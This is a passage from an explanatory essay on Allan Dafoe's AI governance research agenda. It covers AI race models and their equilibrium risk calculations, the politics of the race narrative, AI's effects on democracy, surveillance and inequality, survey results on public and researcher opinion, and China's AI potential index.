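| Hard or nearly impossible | More than $1 billion, perhaps much more | Hold the technology back, or pool resources in a joint project |
| Unknown | Unknown | Favor measures that would help in any of these cases |

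For the medium class, Dafoe describes four views about incentives. Optimists think companies already have good enough reasons to build safe systems. If they're right, governments mainly need to supply standards and information. Others expect incentives to improve after a few accidents lead to lawsuits, consumer pressure or regulation, so they favor strong liability laws and public reporting of accidents. Dafoe points out that this view assumes accidents people can recover from will happen before ones they can't.

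Some people expect incentives to stay imperfect but think humanity will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Muddling through would require years of routine inspection. Pessimists think the pursuit of profit and power, along with overconfidence and rationalization, will keep developers from being patient enough. Dafoe gives the example of a problem that would be manageable if engineers had two years to work on it once the system existed, but almost impossible otherwise. A government that shares this fear should work out how to secure those two years before any company has built the system.

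Dafoe, following Yudkowsky, compares building a safe superintelligence in the hard class to building a rocket for a moon landing without any test launches. Regulators usually learn from failures, but here the first failure could leave no chance to try again.

Dafoe says to measure the cost of safety in whatever unit is most appropriate, but adding 10% to the schedule can have different effects from adding 10% to the budget. If a system takes 20 months to build, 10% more time is two months. A developer with a six-month lead would still be ahead after that delay, while one with a one-month lead would fall behind. Even "easy" safety may therefore take too long in a close race, and a rich company can't always avoid the delay by spending more.

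Developers' spending on safety is weaker evidence about these classes than it may seem. A company that spends 5% of its budget on safety shows what it is willing to pay, but safety could require 2% or 200%. The figure also depends on accounting. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the work as safety or product development. To estimate the production function, researchers would need to match spending with results, such as by recording how much each additional month of testing reduced dangerous behavior.

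Dafoe mentions several arrangements whose value could depend on the nature of the safety problem, including whistleblower protection, a role for AI scientists in decisions, and technical verification of a system's properties. Whistleblower protection is probably the best choice while it is unknown how hard safety will be. It has few downsides if safety turns out to be easy, and if safety is hard, employees may be the first to see that a company is cutting corners.

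### A model of a race

Dafoe defines a technology race as a competition in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains. Competitors are then tempted to give up many values, including transparency and democracy, but he worries especially that they will deploy powerful systems without enough caution. He cites the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Future of Humanity Institute report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

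In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

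The number µ represents how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ = 1, a team gains as much by abandoning safety entirely as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When µ = 4, abandoning safety gains it only a quarter as much as that increase in capability would.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.5 more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by about 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster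 is now one percentage point higher, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

At a safety level of 0.8, winning would be worth more and both teams would reduce their safety efforts. The general solution is *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. In this example the chance of disaster is 50%.

The calculation changes if both teams know both capabilities. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and the laggard's is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which reduces its score to 0.5. The laggard could match that score only by giving up safety completely, which would make disaster certain. If the leader were any safer, the laggard could win while keeping a little safety, so it would try. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, again up to 1. The chance of disaster here is 70%,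 and it would be 90% if the lead were only 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Applying their formulas to four situations gives these average chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
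| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The comparisons between rows and columns are more useful than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts because nobody knows µ or *e* for real AI companies. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model, and so does a technology that rewards capability more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research toward approaches where cutting corners brings little advantage.

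Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, supports the usual result with a newer model. It shows that splitting an industry into more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

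### When information makes a race more dangerous

The most surprising result in the table is that the race is safest when teams don't know their positions. A team without this information can't tell whether cutting corners will help it, but a leader that sees a rival close behind knows that it will.

Armstrong and colleagues reach this result by assuming that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They describe how far a lead in performance determines the winner with a parameter they call decisiveness, *m*. For two states with net performance *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state's chance of winning is:

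1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if *m* = 1, 77% if *m* = 6 and 98% if *m* = 20. As *m* approaches infinity, the formula reproduces the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. This suggests that danger grows as a technology matures and researchers can see which efforts will succeed. Luck also changes the effect of information. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, making both states' capabilities public increases the risk only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, because states with very different capabilities discover the gap and compete less.

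They illustrate the point with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly, but learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The example only partly fits the theory, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

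A later model by Fudenberg and Koh gives another reason to doubt that secrecy is safer. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes it, two firms choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Companies that want to slow down together have to decide whether to trust each other's restraint, and they need to see what the others are doing. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each team makes one choice, does not include this decision.

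### Whether a smaller lead is more dangerous

Dafoe asks whether it is a robust conclusion that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller. If so, he writes, it would arguably be better for AI leaders to keep their capabilities from spreading, for instance by closing off their research. That advice would also suit any company or country that wanted to stay ahead for selfish reasons.

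Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the claim when capabilities are public, since the leader's safety rises with its lead. In a footnote, Dafoe cites a counterexample from economics, Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004). Hörner models two firms that innovate repeatedly and finds that competition is not generally fiercest when they are closest. Effort can peak when the gap is large, because a firm that is far enough ahead invests to make its lead durable, while a firm that is behind invests to keep its rival from getting away. This doesn't settle the question about safety, because Hörner's firms choose how hard to work, not how much danger to impose on everyone else.

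*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −*e* if it loses. As a state learns more, it can deploy the same technology more safely. In one example, the basic version carries an 11% risk of disaster for a state that is behind and 1% once that state has caught up.

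A simplified case with the same payoffs shows when a laggard will risk deploying. Suppose it will lose if it waits, but if it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing. With enmity at 0.6, waiting is worth −0.60 and deploying is worth −0.40, so it deploys. With enmity at 0.1, waiting is worth −0.10 and deploying is worth −0.15, so it waits. A weaker laggard may wait even with enmity at 0.6, because deploying would be worth −0.61 if its chance of winning were only 5%.

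The most dangerous competitor is a hostile laggard that is close enough to have a real chance of winning. The leader may hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. As the laggard catches up, the risk rises if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, as Dafoe's original proposition suggests, but falls if enmity is high and the laggard is capable.

The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how a race can end. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team far behind can't win, so its desperation doesn't matter. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can still win or cause a disaster, and states can become safer by waiting. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a company with a weaker system could still gain a decisive advantage by deploying it first. That seems plausible for a cyberweapon but less so for a commercial product, since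 customers can switch to a better one a month later.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. Falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. People playing an idealized game have much less to lose than a government does, but the result fits the theory.

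These results don't by themselves show that outsiders should help a laggard catch up. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying them so generally, and note that reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying may work better. Anyone who wanted to adjust the gap would also have to measure it, and a mistake could turn a weak laggard into a dangerous one. Dafoe's general claim that close races are dangerous isn't robust, so a policy of protecting the leader's margin needs a better justification.

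### When safer technology increases the risk

The same model implies that improving the safety production function, by making safety cheaper or better, can make a disaster more likely, because it encourages states to deploy systems they otherwise wouldn't. Economists call this risk compensation.

In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. A research breakthrough that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy, making a disaster more likely overall. Further reductions would help, because both states would already be deploying and each deployment would be safer.

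Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety advances until the advances are large enough to reduce the danger substantially. They mention autonomous weapons, which governments might field once the weapons seem safe enough, even if they are still far from safe. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that firms race perpetually when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. GovAI has also released a web app for exploring the trade-off between safety and performance.

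This argument is a poor reason to withhold most safety research. It applies when competitors would otherwise hold back. Companies that already release their most capable systems to the public are not holding back, so making those systems safer reduces the danger. The argument is stronger for a military system that nobody has yet dared to use.

### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, object to describing AI development as a race. They distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of the race narrative. They argue that the narrative could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They accept that it reflects real changes, such as China's announced ambitions and companies' competition for scarce researchers, but ask researchers to consider other ways of describing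 AI development that would encourage collaboration.

Dafoe similarly worried, in the podcast episode by Wiblin and Harris, that an arms race can begin merely because each side believes the other thinks it is in one. A country that considers AI unimportant still has to worry about a rival that considers it decisive, since the rival may take risks to get it. His example was Russian president Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin apparently improvised the remark while commenting on students' science projects at a televised event. Putin also said that Russia would share its AI with the world, which attracted much less attention.

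In the agenda, Dafoe cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and turns their objection into a research question, asking how far policymakers and the public already "perceive or invoke a race logic". He also asks what might serve as a "Sputnik moment", an event that shocks a country into competing as the Soviet satellite did in 1957. He thought the closest so far was AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, mostly for people in countries where the game is esteemed. Still, he kept "race dynamics" as a heading, and later researchers were not always as careful as he recommended. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues quoted Putin's remark as an example of the view that such technologies bring sudden shifts in power, without mentioning the science projects.

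In the race models, hostile rhetoric could make disaster more likely by increasing enmity between teams. In the two-team example with public capabilities and µ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%, even though neither team's technology has changed. False beliefs about a rival can have a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the American atomic bomb project, and that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

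The objection is still current. In June 2026 the Bennett School at Cambridge published a collection of essays challenging the idea that AI is a zero-sum competition. The contributors warn that this framing can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, argue against it by citing the risk of losing ground to competitors. It warns that officials in a future race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

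Researchers can't study the dangers of competition without describing it, and avoiding the word "race" won't make it go away. They can say who is competing and for what. Two companies trying to hire the same engineer have little in common with two armies developing the same weapon, and calling both an "AI race" makes competition for staff sound like a military contest.

### What the race models leave out

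Most of these models assume that making a system safer makes it perform worse, which is often false for ordinary products. A coding assistant that deletes its user's files is both unsafe and hard to sell, so competition gives its developer a reason to fix it. The models apply best to dangers that customers don't notice or that affect other people.

The models also include no courts, regulators or employees who refuse to go along, and they treat each company or country as a single decision-maker. The engineers who disabled the emergency brake in Uber's self-driving car were partly trying to impress a new chief executive, a motive that such models leave out. A disaster in these models also ends the game, so nobody can learn from a small accident and become more careful. Dafoe's more hopeful views about the medium class depend on that kind of learning.

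Armstrong and colleagues mostly leave out misperception and overconfidence, two other obstacles to safety on Dafoe's list. The teams in their model know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers have to estimate it, and their errors can be dangerous even without a race. Suppose five labs could each release a system with a true 10% risk of disaster, and they estimate the risk at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. Their average estimate is correct, but if each lab would release a system at any risk below 5%, the lab with the lowest estimate will release it. Sharing information would make this situation safer, because the labs would learn about the danger itself and not just about who is ahead.

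## Studying power, work and public opinion within countries

Race models treat each country as a single decision-maker, so they can't show how AI might change who makes the decisions. Dafoe covers this question in the first chapter of AI politics, his second cluster. He asks how AI could change forms of government, how job losses and rising inequality could change what voters demand, and when public opinion might force a government to act.

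### Six factors behind liberal democracy

Dafoe lists six factors that seem especially important to whether a government is liberal and democratic. He wants researchers to work out how AI is likely to affect each one and then propose safeguards against the harmful trends. The table shows the possibilities he mentions.

| Factor | Danger to liberal democracy | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of wealth | A few firms and their owners collect most of the gains | – |
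| Surveillance | The state learns people's behavior, intentions and social networks | Officials become more accountable; investigators search data without reading it |
| Repression | Weapons replace soldiers who might refuse orders | – |
| Persuasion | States influence large numbers of people effectively | – |
| Personal advisers | Filters show people only what they already believe | Citizens take part in politics better informed and with less effort |
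| Collective action | – | People with neglected views find one another and coordinate |

His example of collective action is an American who would vote for a third party if 40% of the other voters agreed to do so too. Suppose 45 out of 100 voters make this promise. Software that counts the promises can show each of them that 44 of the other 99 have joined, which is enough, so all 45 vote for the third party. If only 30 had promised, they could vote for their usual parties instead of wasting their votes on the third party.

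AI could also find potential supporters by searching social media for people who share a neglected position. A government could use the same search to find its opponents, so the tool is most useful to citizens in countries where organizing is already safe.

Dafoe expected personal AI advisers to arrive late because they seemed to require abilities close to AGI. Chatbots now answer political questions for anyone with a phone, so researchers can study the influence of such advisers earlier than he expected.

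Dafoe gives three reasons for including domestic politics in an agenda about extreme risks. Domestic trends indicate whether democracy will last. They affect what kind of American and Chinese governments will handle advanced AI. They also affect which global institutions countries could agree to build.

### Repression without soldiers

The agenda repeats Dafoe's warning that autonomous weapons could let a dictator rule without soldiers' consent. Needing that consent limits a ruler even if no soldier ever refuses an order, because a ruler who doubts the army will obey has a reason to compromise. Surveillance and lie detection would add to the danger by helping the state find opponents before they could organize.

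The ruler would still depend on some people, such as the engineers who build the weapons and the technicians who maintain them. But they would be a much smaller group than an army, and so much easier to watch and reward.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of 524 machine learning researchers in which 58% strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons. If their own organization decided to do such work, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies.

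Google employees had already tried this kind of refusal in 2018, when more than 3,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Defense Department. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the program continued with other suppliers, and American forces later used Maven in their operations. Engineers who refuse can delay a project or make it more expensive, but a government can often hire someone else, which a ruler cannot do when the whole army refuses.

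Dafoe asks for safeguards against automated repression without proposing any. A legislature could require human crews for every weapon that the state uses at home. It would have to pass that law before the state acquired automated weapons, because a ruler who already had them could ignore it.

### Searching for crimes without reading everything

As a safeguard for surveillance, Dafoe suggests searching data while it stays encrypted, which could reduce how much privacy people give up for security. He refers readers to Ben Garfinkel's work on the subject.

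In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel explained the idea with the example of a bag that may contain a bomb. A police officer who searches the bag sees everything in it. An officer with a bomb-sniffing dog opens the bag only if the dog barks, so most people with harmless bags keep their privacy.

Fully homomorphic encryption, which dates from 2009, could do something similar with data. It lets a computer perform any calculation on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer. In a toy version that can only add, someone hides the number 5 by adding a secret 100 to it, and hides 7 by adding a secret 200. A clerk who sees only 105 and 207 can add them to get 312. Whoever knows the secrets then subtracts 300 to get the total, 12, while the clerk learns neither of the original numbers.

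Dafoe also mentions secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result from data that each keeps private. After three robberies, for example, phone companies could work out which phones had been near all three, without giving the police the numbers of the thousands of phones that had been near only one.

In *Recent Developments in Cryptography and Potential Long-Term Consequences*, Garfinkel (2017) makes eight speculative predictions, one of which concerns privacy-preserving surveillance. Another is that governments will lose many of the channels they now watch as more people encrypt their messages. End-to-end encryption, which is meant to keep even the service provider from reading a message, may have gained more than a billion users in 2016 alone. Garfinkel is cautious about all eight and names the inefficiency of fully homomorphic encryption as one obstacle.

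Faster encryption wouldn't prevent false alarms. Suppose a program scans the records of 50 million people, 5,000 of whom are planning serious crimes. It flags 90% of those 5,000 and 1% of everyone else. Investigators would open the records of 4,500 criminals and about 500,000 innocent people. That is much less intrusive than reading all 50 million records, but still very intrusive.

Encryption also doesn't determine what the state may look for. Software that can detect bomb plots can also be trained to detect dissidents, and the encryption would work equally well for both searches. A court or legislature has to set the limits, so this safeguard is most useful in countries where those institutions are already independent, and it could still do a lot of good there. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* points out that the tools of digital repression, most evident in China's treatment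 of the Uyghurs, are also prevalent in democracies.

### From digital products to angry voters

Dafoe thinks AI is very likely to increase inequality, and his argument starts with how little it costs to copy a digital product once it has been developed. A company that spends $100 million developing a program needs to recover only $1 from each of 100 million customers, while a rival with the same costs and 10 million customers needs $10 from each. The larger company can charge less, so it tends to take the whole market. AI makes this more common by greatly increasing the range of products that companies can digitize. Dafoe's examples of near-monopolies are Google in search, Facebook in social networks and Amazon in online shopping.

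He connects these "superstar" firms to a fall in the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. The labor share can fall even if no company changes the fraction of its income it spends on wages. Suppose ordinary firms pay 70% of their income in wages and superstar firms pay 30%. If superstar firms grow from a tenth of the economy to half of it, the labor share drops from 66% to 50%.

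Dafoe thinks AI will also displace middle-class jobs, and that the jobs that replace them tend to pay less. He expects workers' share of income to keep shrinking with human-level AI. Ownership of capital is more unequal than the ability to earn wages, so a shift from wages to profits increases inequality. He expects voters to demand redistribution, especially from the dominant AI companies. This expectation later led researchers to study ways of sharing AI's profits.

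The last step is uncertain, because people who feel threatened by automation don't always ask for redistribution. Dafoe cites three studies of how they respond:

- Thewissen and Rueda (2017) used survey data from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. People with more automatable jobs were more supportive of redistribution.
- Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2018) studied 15 European democracies. People more exposed to automation were more supportive of nationalist and radical-right parties.
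- Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared American electoral districts. Those more exposed to automation gave more support to Donald Trump in 2016.

A government would have to plan differently for a larger welfare state than for a nationalist revolt, so it matters which response is more common. The American study compares districts, so it can't show that the workers at risk were the ones who voted for Trump. All three studies predate the language models that now do office work.

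Office workers may respond differently from factory workers. For example, a graduate who can't find a first office job may want something quite different from someone who has lost a factory job. Researchers would need new data to find out.

### What Sputnik showed about the public

Dafoe gives public opinion its own section because it has changed technology policy before, as in the bans on genetically modified organisms and nuclear energy. His main example is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration, which did not want a space race, tried to persuade the public that the satellite was unimportant. Even so, within months Sputnik had changed American technology policy, and the government had set up ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA.

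Dafoe concludes that public opinion does not simply reflect what elites want. But Eisenhower's opponents in the Senate were elites too, and they held hearings that kept the public alarmed. The Sputnik case may therefore show that the public has most influence when leaders disagree and some of them can benefit from its fears.

To anticipate such reactions, Dafoe recommends surveys that present people with scenarios, and studies of groups that have already experienced something others may face later, such as sudden job losses or a new form of surveillance. He worries that public reactions could lead to overly reactive regulation. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more democratic reason for this research, which is that the public has a major stake in AI and should have a voice in policy.

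### What Americans thought in 2018

The first cohort's most substantial work on domestic politics used surveys. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults, which the polling company YouGov conducted in June 2018.

After reading a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, such as translation and disease diagnosis, 41% of respondents supported its development, 22% opposed it, and most of the rest were neutral. Support was much higher among people with household incomes above $100,000 (59%) than among those with incomes below $30,000 (33%). It was also higher among college graduates (57%) than among people with a high school education or less (29%), and higher among men (47%) than women (35%). Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are more vulnerable to automation may be less enthusiastic about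 AI. If so, the automation of office work could reduce the high support among college graduates.

Eighty-two percent of respondents agreed that AI or robots require careful management, but only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41% for technology companies. They most trusted university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) to *develop* AI.

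Respondents also rated the importance of five problems, from a list of 13, that companies and governments might need to manage over the next ten years. Surveillance, fake and harmful content, cyberattacks and data privacy rated highest, although all 13 were considered at least somewhat important on average. People gave less importance to preventing failures that could kill a tenth of humanity than to keeping AI aligned with human values, which the survey illustrated with physical harm to users. Zhang and Dafoe infer that people gave lower ratings to dangers they considered unlikely.

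More people disagreed than agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, but this made no significant difference. Agreement was 12 percentage points lower than in 2003, but the 2003 question was about "computers and factory automation" and interviewers asked it by telephone.

People were more pessimistic about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. 34% expected the long-run effect on humanity to be harmful, while 26% expected it to be good. The 34% included 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, while experts expected them much later.

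Even so, respondents ranked AI low among 15 global risks for the next decade. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, an online chapter of the same study, warns against taking respondents' probability estimates literally. The average answers implied that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within ten years, perhaps because many people chose options near the middle of the scale.

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether messages about an arms race with China would change opinions. Neither a nationalist message nor an appeal to common humanity had a clear effect. A warning about the risk of catastrophic war slightly reduced support for military investment in AI. Many respondents saw no conflict between investing more to keep up with China and cooperating with it, which suggests that advocates of cooperation have to explain the trade-off.

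### What machine learning researchers thought

Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers similar questions in September and October 2019, in the survey that also collected forecasts. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 17% completed at least part of the survey. The researchers and the public agreed on many problems, including privacy, surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars. They disagreed most about China, the military and the United Nations, as these average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3 show.

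| Question | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of managing US–China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 |
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Trust in the US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |

The researchers rated competition with China lowest of the 13 problems, although AI races are central to Dafoe's agenda. Zhang and colleagues caution that the question's wording may explain the low rating. Researchers may have thought the danger was real but doubted that companies and governments could reduce it by managing it carefully.

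A change in wording also makes the safety results harder to compare. In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 47% in 2016. The 2016 question covered work aimed mainly at reducing risks, while the later definition included making systems more robust and better at following their operators' intentions. Most developers want these improvements anyway, so support for safety work may have grown less than it appears.

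Respondents also supported some limits on openness. A majority (59%) agreed that institutions should review research for possible harm before publishing it. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

### How later polls compare

Americans are more negative about AI in 2026 than in 2018, but it is hard to say by how much. Many later pollsters asked whether AI is developing too fast or how much it worries people. A person can support a technology and still want it to develop more slowly, so the answers aren't directly comparable with the 41% who supported AI in 2018. Zhang and Dafoe also showed people mostly helpful uses of AI just before asking for their opinion, which may have increased support.

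Questions about extinction are even harder to compare. The 12% in 2018 chose catastrophe as the outcome they expected, while another poll might ask how concerned people are that AI could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks AI will probably be good, but that there is a one in ten chance it will kill everyone, could answer "on balance good" in the 2018 survey and "very concerned" in the other poll. Measuring how far opinion has shifted would require repeating the 2018 questions.

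### The questions the cohort left alone

Apart from these surveys and Garfinkel's work on cryptography, the first cohort did little on most of the chapter's subjects, including automated repression, political persuasion, personal advisers, collective action, and how inequality and job losses affect democracy. Dafoe still considered some of these subjects important in his 2020 essay, writing that AI could dramatically reduce labor's share of income and make surveillance and repression cheaper. Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence*, a guide for students choosing a research topic, includes the agenda's question of how inequality and job displacement affect liberalism. In March 2026, the Packard Foundation's *AI x Democracy* still described the study of AI and democracy as an emerging field.

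Dafoe writes that these questions are generally less relevant if timelines are short, for example if AGI arrives within ten years. Inequality often takes decades to change a country's form of government, so a researcher who expected AGI by 2028 could reasonably work on something else. But most of the experts surveyed at the time expected human-level AI much later.

The reason is also weaker for some questions than for others. Automated repression doesn't require AGI. If AGI does come soon, the governments already in power will handle it, which makes their character more important. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in the months after Sputnik.

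## Studying economic rivalry and government control of AI

The agenda's chapter on international political economy covers how politics affects the production and distribution of wealth across borders. Dafoe asks what countries will do if a few foreign companies earn most of the profits from AI, and when a state might begin to treat AI as a matter of national security rather than as an industry.

### From returns to scale to AI nationalism

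Dafoe thinks AI adds to the advantage that low copying costs already give large digital firms. Each customer also supplies data, which the firm can use to improve its AI and attract more customers. Clustering in places like Silicon Valley benefits firms too. If these trends persist, they could lead to an international oligopoly, in which a few firms capture most of the value from AI services.

In 2018, countries without an AI industry worried that they would miss the most rewarding part of the business. Dafoe expects such worries could lead to "AI nationalism", a term from a June 2018 essay by the investor Ian Hogarth. Governments would spend heavily to keep AI capabilities at home and support national champions, domestic companies strong enough to compete abroad. They can also hinder foreign companies. Dafoe cites China's exclusion of Google and Facebook, and the European Union's rulings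 against Apple and Google.

He bases this expectation on strategic-trade theory, which economists use for industries with room for only a few firms. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion if it had a market to itself, but two competing companies would lose $1 billion each. If one government promises its company $2 billion to enter, that company profits whatever its rival does. A rival without a subsidy stays out, and the first country gains $10 billion in profits for $2 billion of public money. If both governments make the promise, both companies enter. Each company ends up with $1 billion, but each country's taxpayers have paid $2 billion, so both countries are worse off than if neither company had entered.

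Subsidies may also fail because talent and profits flow to the existing leaders anyway. Dafoe asks whether a country like Canada can avoid this, and notes that DeepMind had recently opened two offices there, which suggests that at least one well-informed company thought it could. If a country taxes AI companies to retrain displaced workers, the companies may move abroad, so he also asks whether governments could negotiate and enforce a global tax system.

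Dafoe considers this economic research most relevant as long as AI does not provide a strategic military benefit. Once it does, he expects international security concerns to dominate, or at least heavily shape, economic considerations. A government that sees AI as an export industry wants its companies to sell to everyone, including rivals, but it may forbid those sales if it comes to see AI as a source of military power.

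### Measuring China's position

China was the obvious country to study, because it had kept out American competitors and announced that it intended to lead the world in AI. In July 2017 its State Council published a plan to build a core AI industry with an output of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, by 2030. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) examined this strategy using statistics, translated Chinese policy texts, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions.

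Ding argued that China's ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests, rather than following a single plan directed from Beijing, as was commonly believed. The city of Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council acted. Ding also found Chinese scholars debating AI safety and ethics, including in a book by the research institute of the technology company Tencent that called for "strong regulations".

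To test the claim that China was winning, Ding built an AI Potential Index, which estimates each country's share of the world's AI capabilities. He identified four drivers of AI development, found measurable proxies for each, and averaged the four results with equal weights.

| Driver | Proxies (share of world total) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
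| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; startup funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

China therefore had about half of America's potential. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese company Baidu, believed data mattered most and would put China ahead. Ding calculated that data would have to be weighted more than four times as heavily as each other driver for the two countries to tie. His figures give about 5.2 times, which makes Qi Lu's claim even harder to defend.

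Ding called the index a first cut and warned that the exact numbers mattered less than their relative sizes. Some of the proxies are very rough. China's share of startup funding jumped from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, and leaving out that proxy lowers China's score from 17 to 14. Ding counted phone users because he couldn't find comparable figures for the data each country held. But American companies also collect data from customers abroad, so the 5.5 for the United States is surely too low.

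Averaging also assumes that a country can make up for weakness in one driver with strength in another. If the drivers are complements, as in the agenda's MIN function, the weakest one determines the score. China would then score 5.8 because of its hardware and the United States 5.5 because of its data. This near tie is implausible, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the method.

The individual drivers have been more useful than the total. In 2025 MERICS, a German institute that studies China, judged that the country was closing in on the United States in AI models and applications. China still had limited access to advanced chips, and hardware problems were hindering wider deployment. Ding had identified hardware as China's weakest driver by far and warned that catching up might take a long time, if it happened at all.

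In hindsight, the 2017 plan also looks less like a bid for superintelligence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders at the time were mainly thinking of specific applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and industrial automation, and did not yet see the potential of generative AI.

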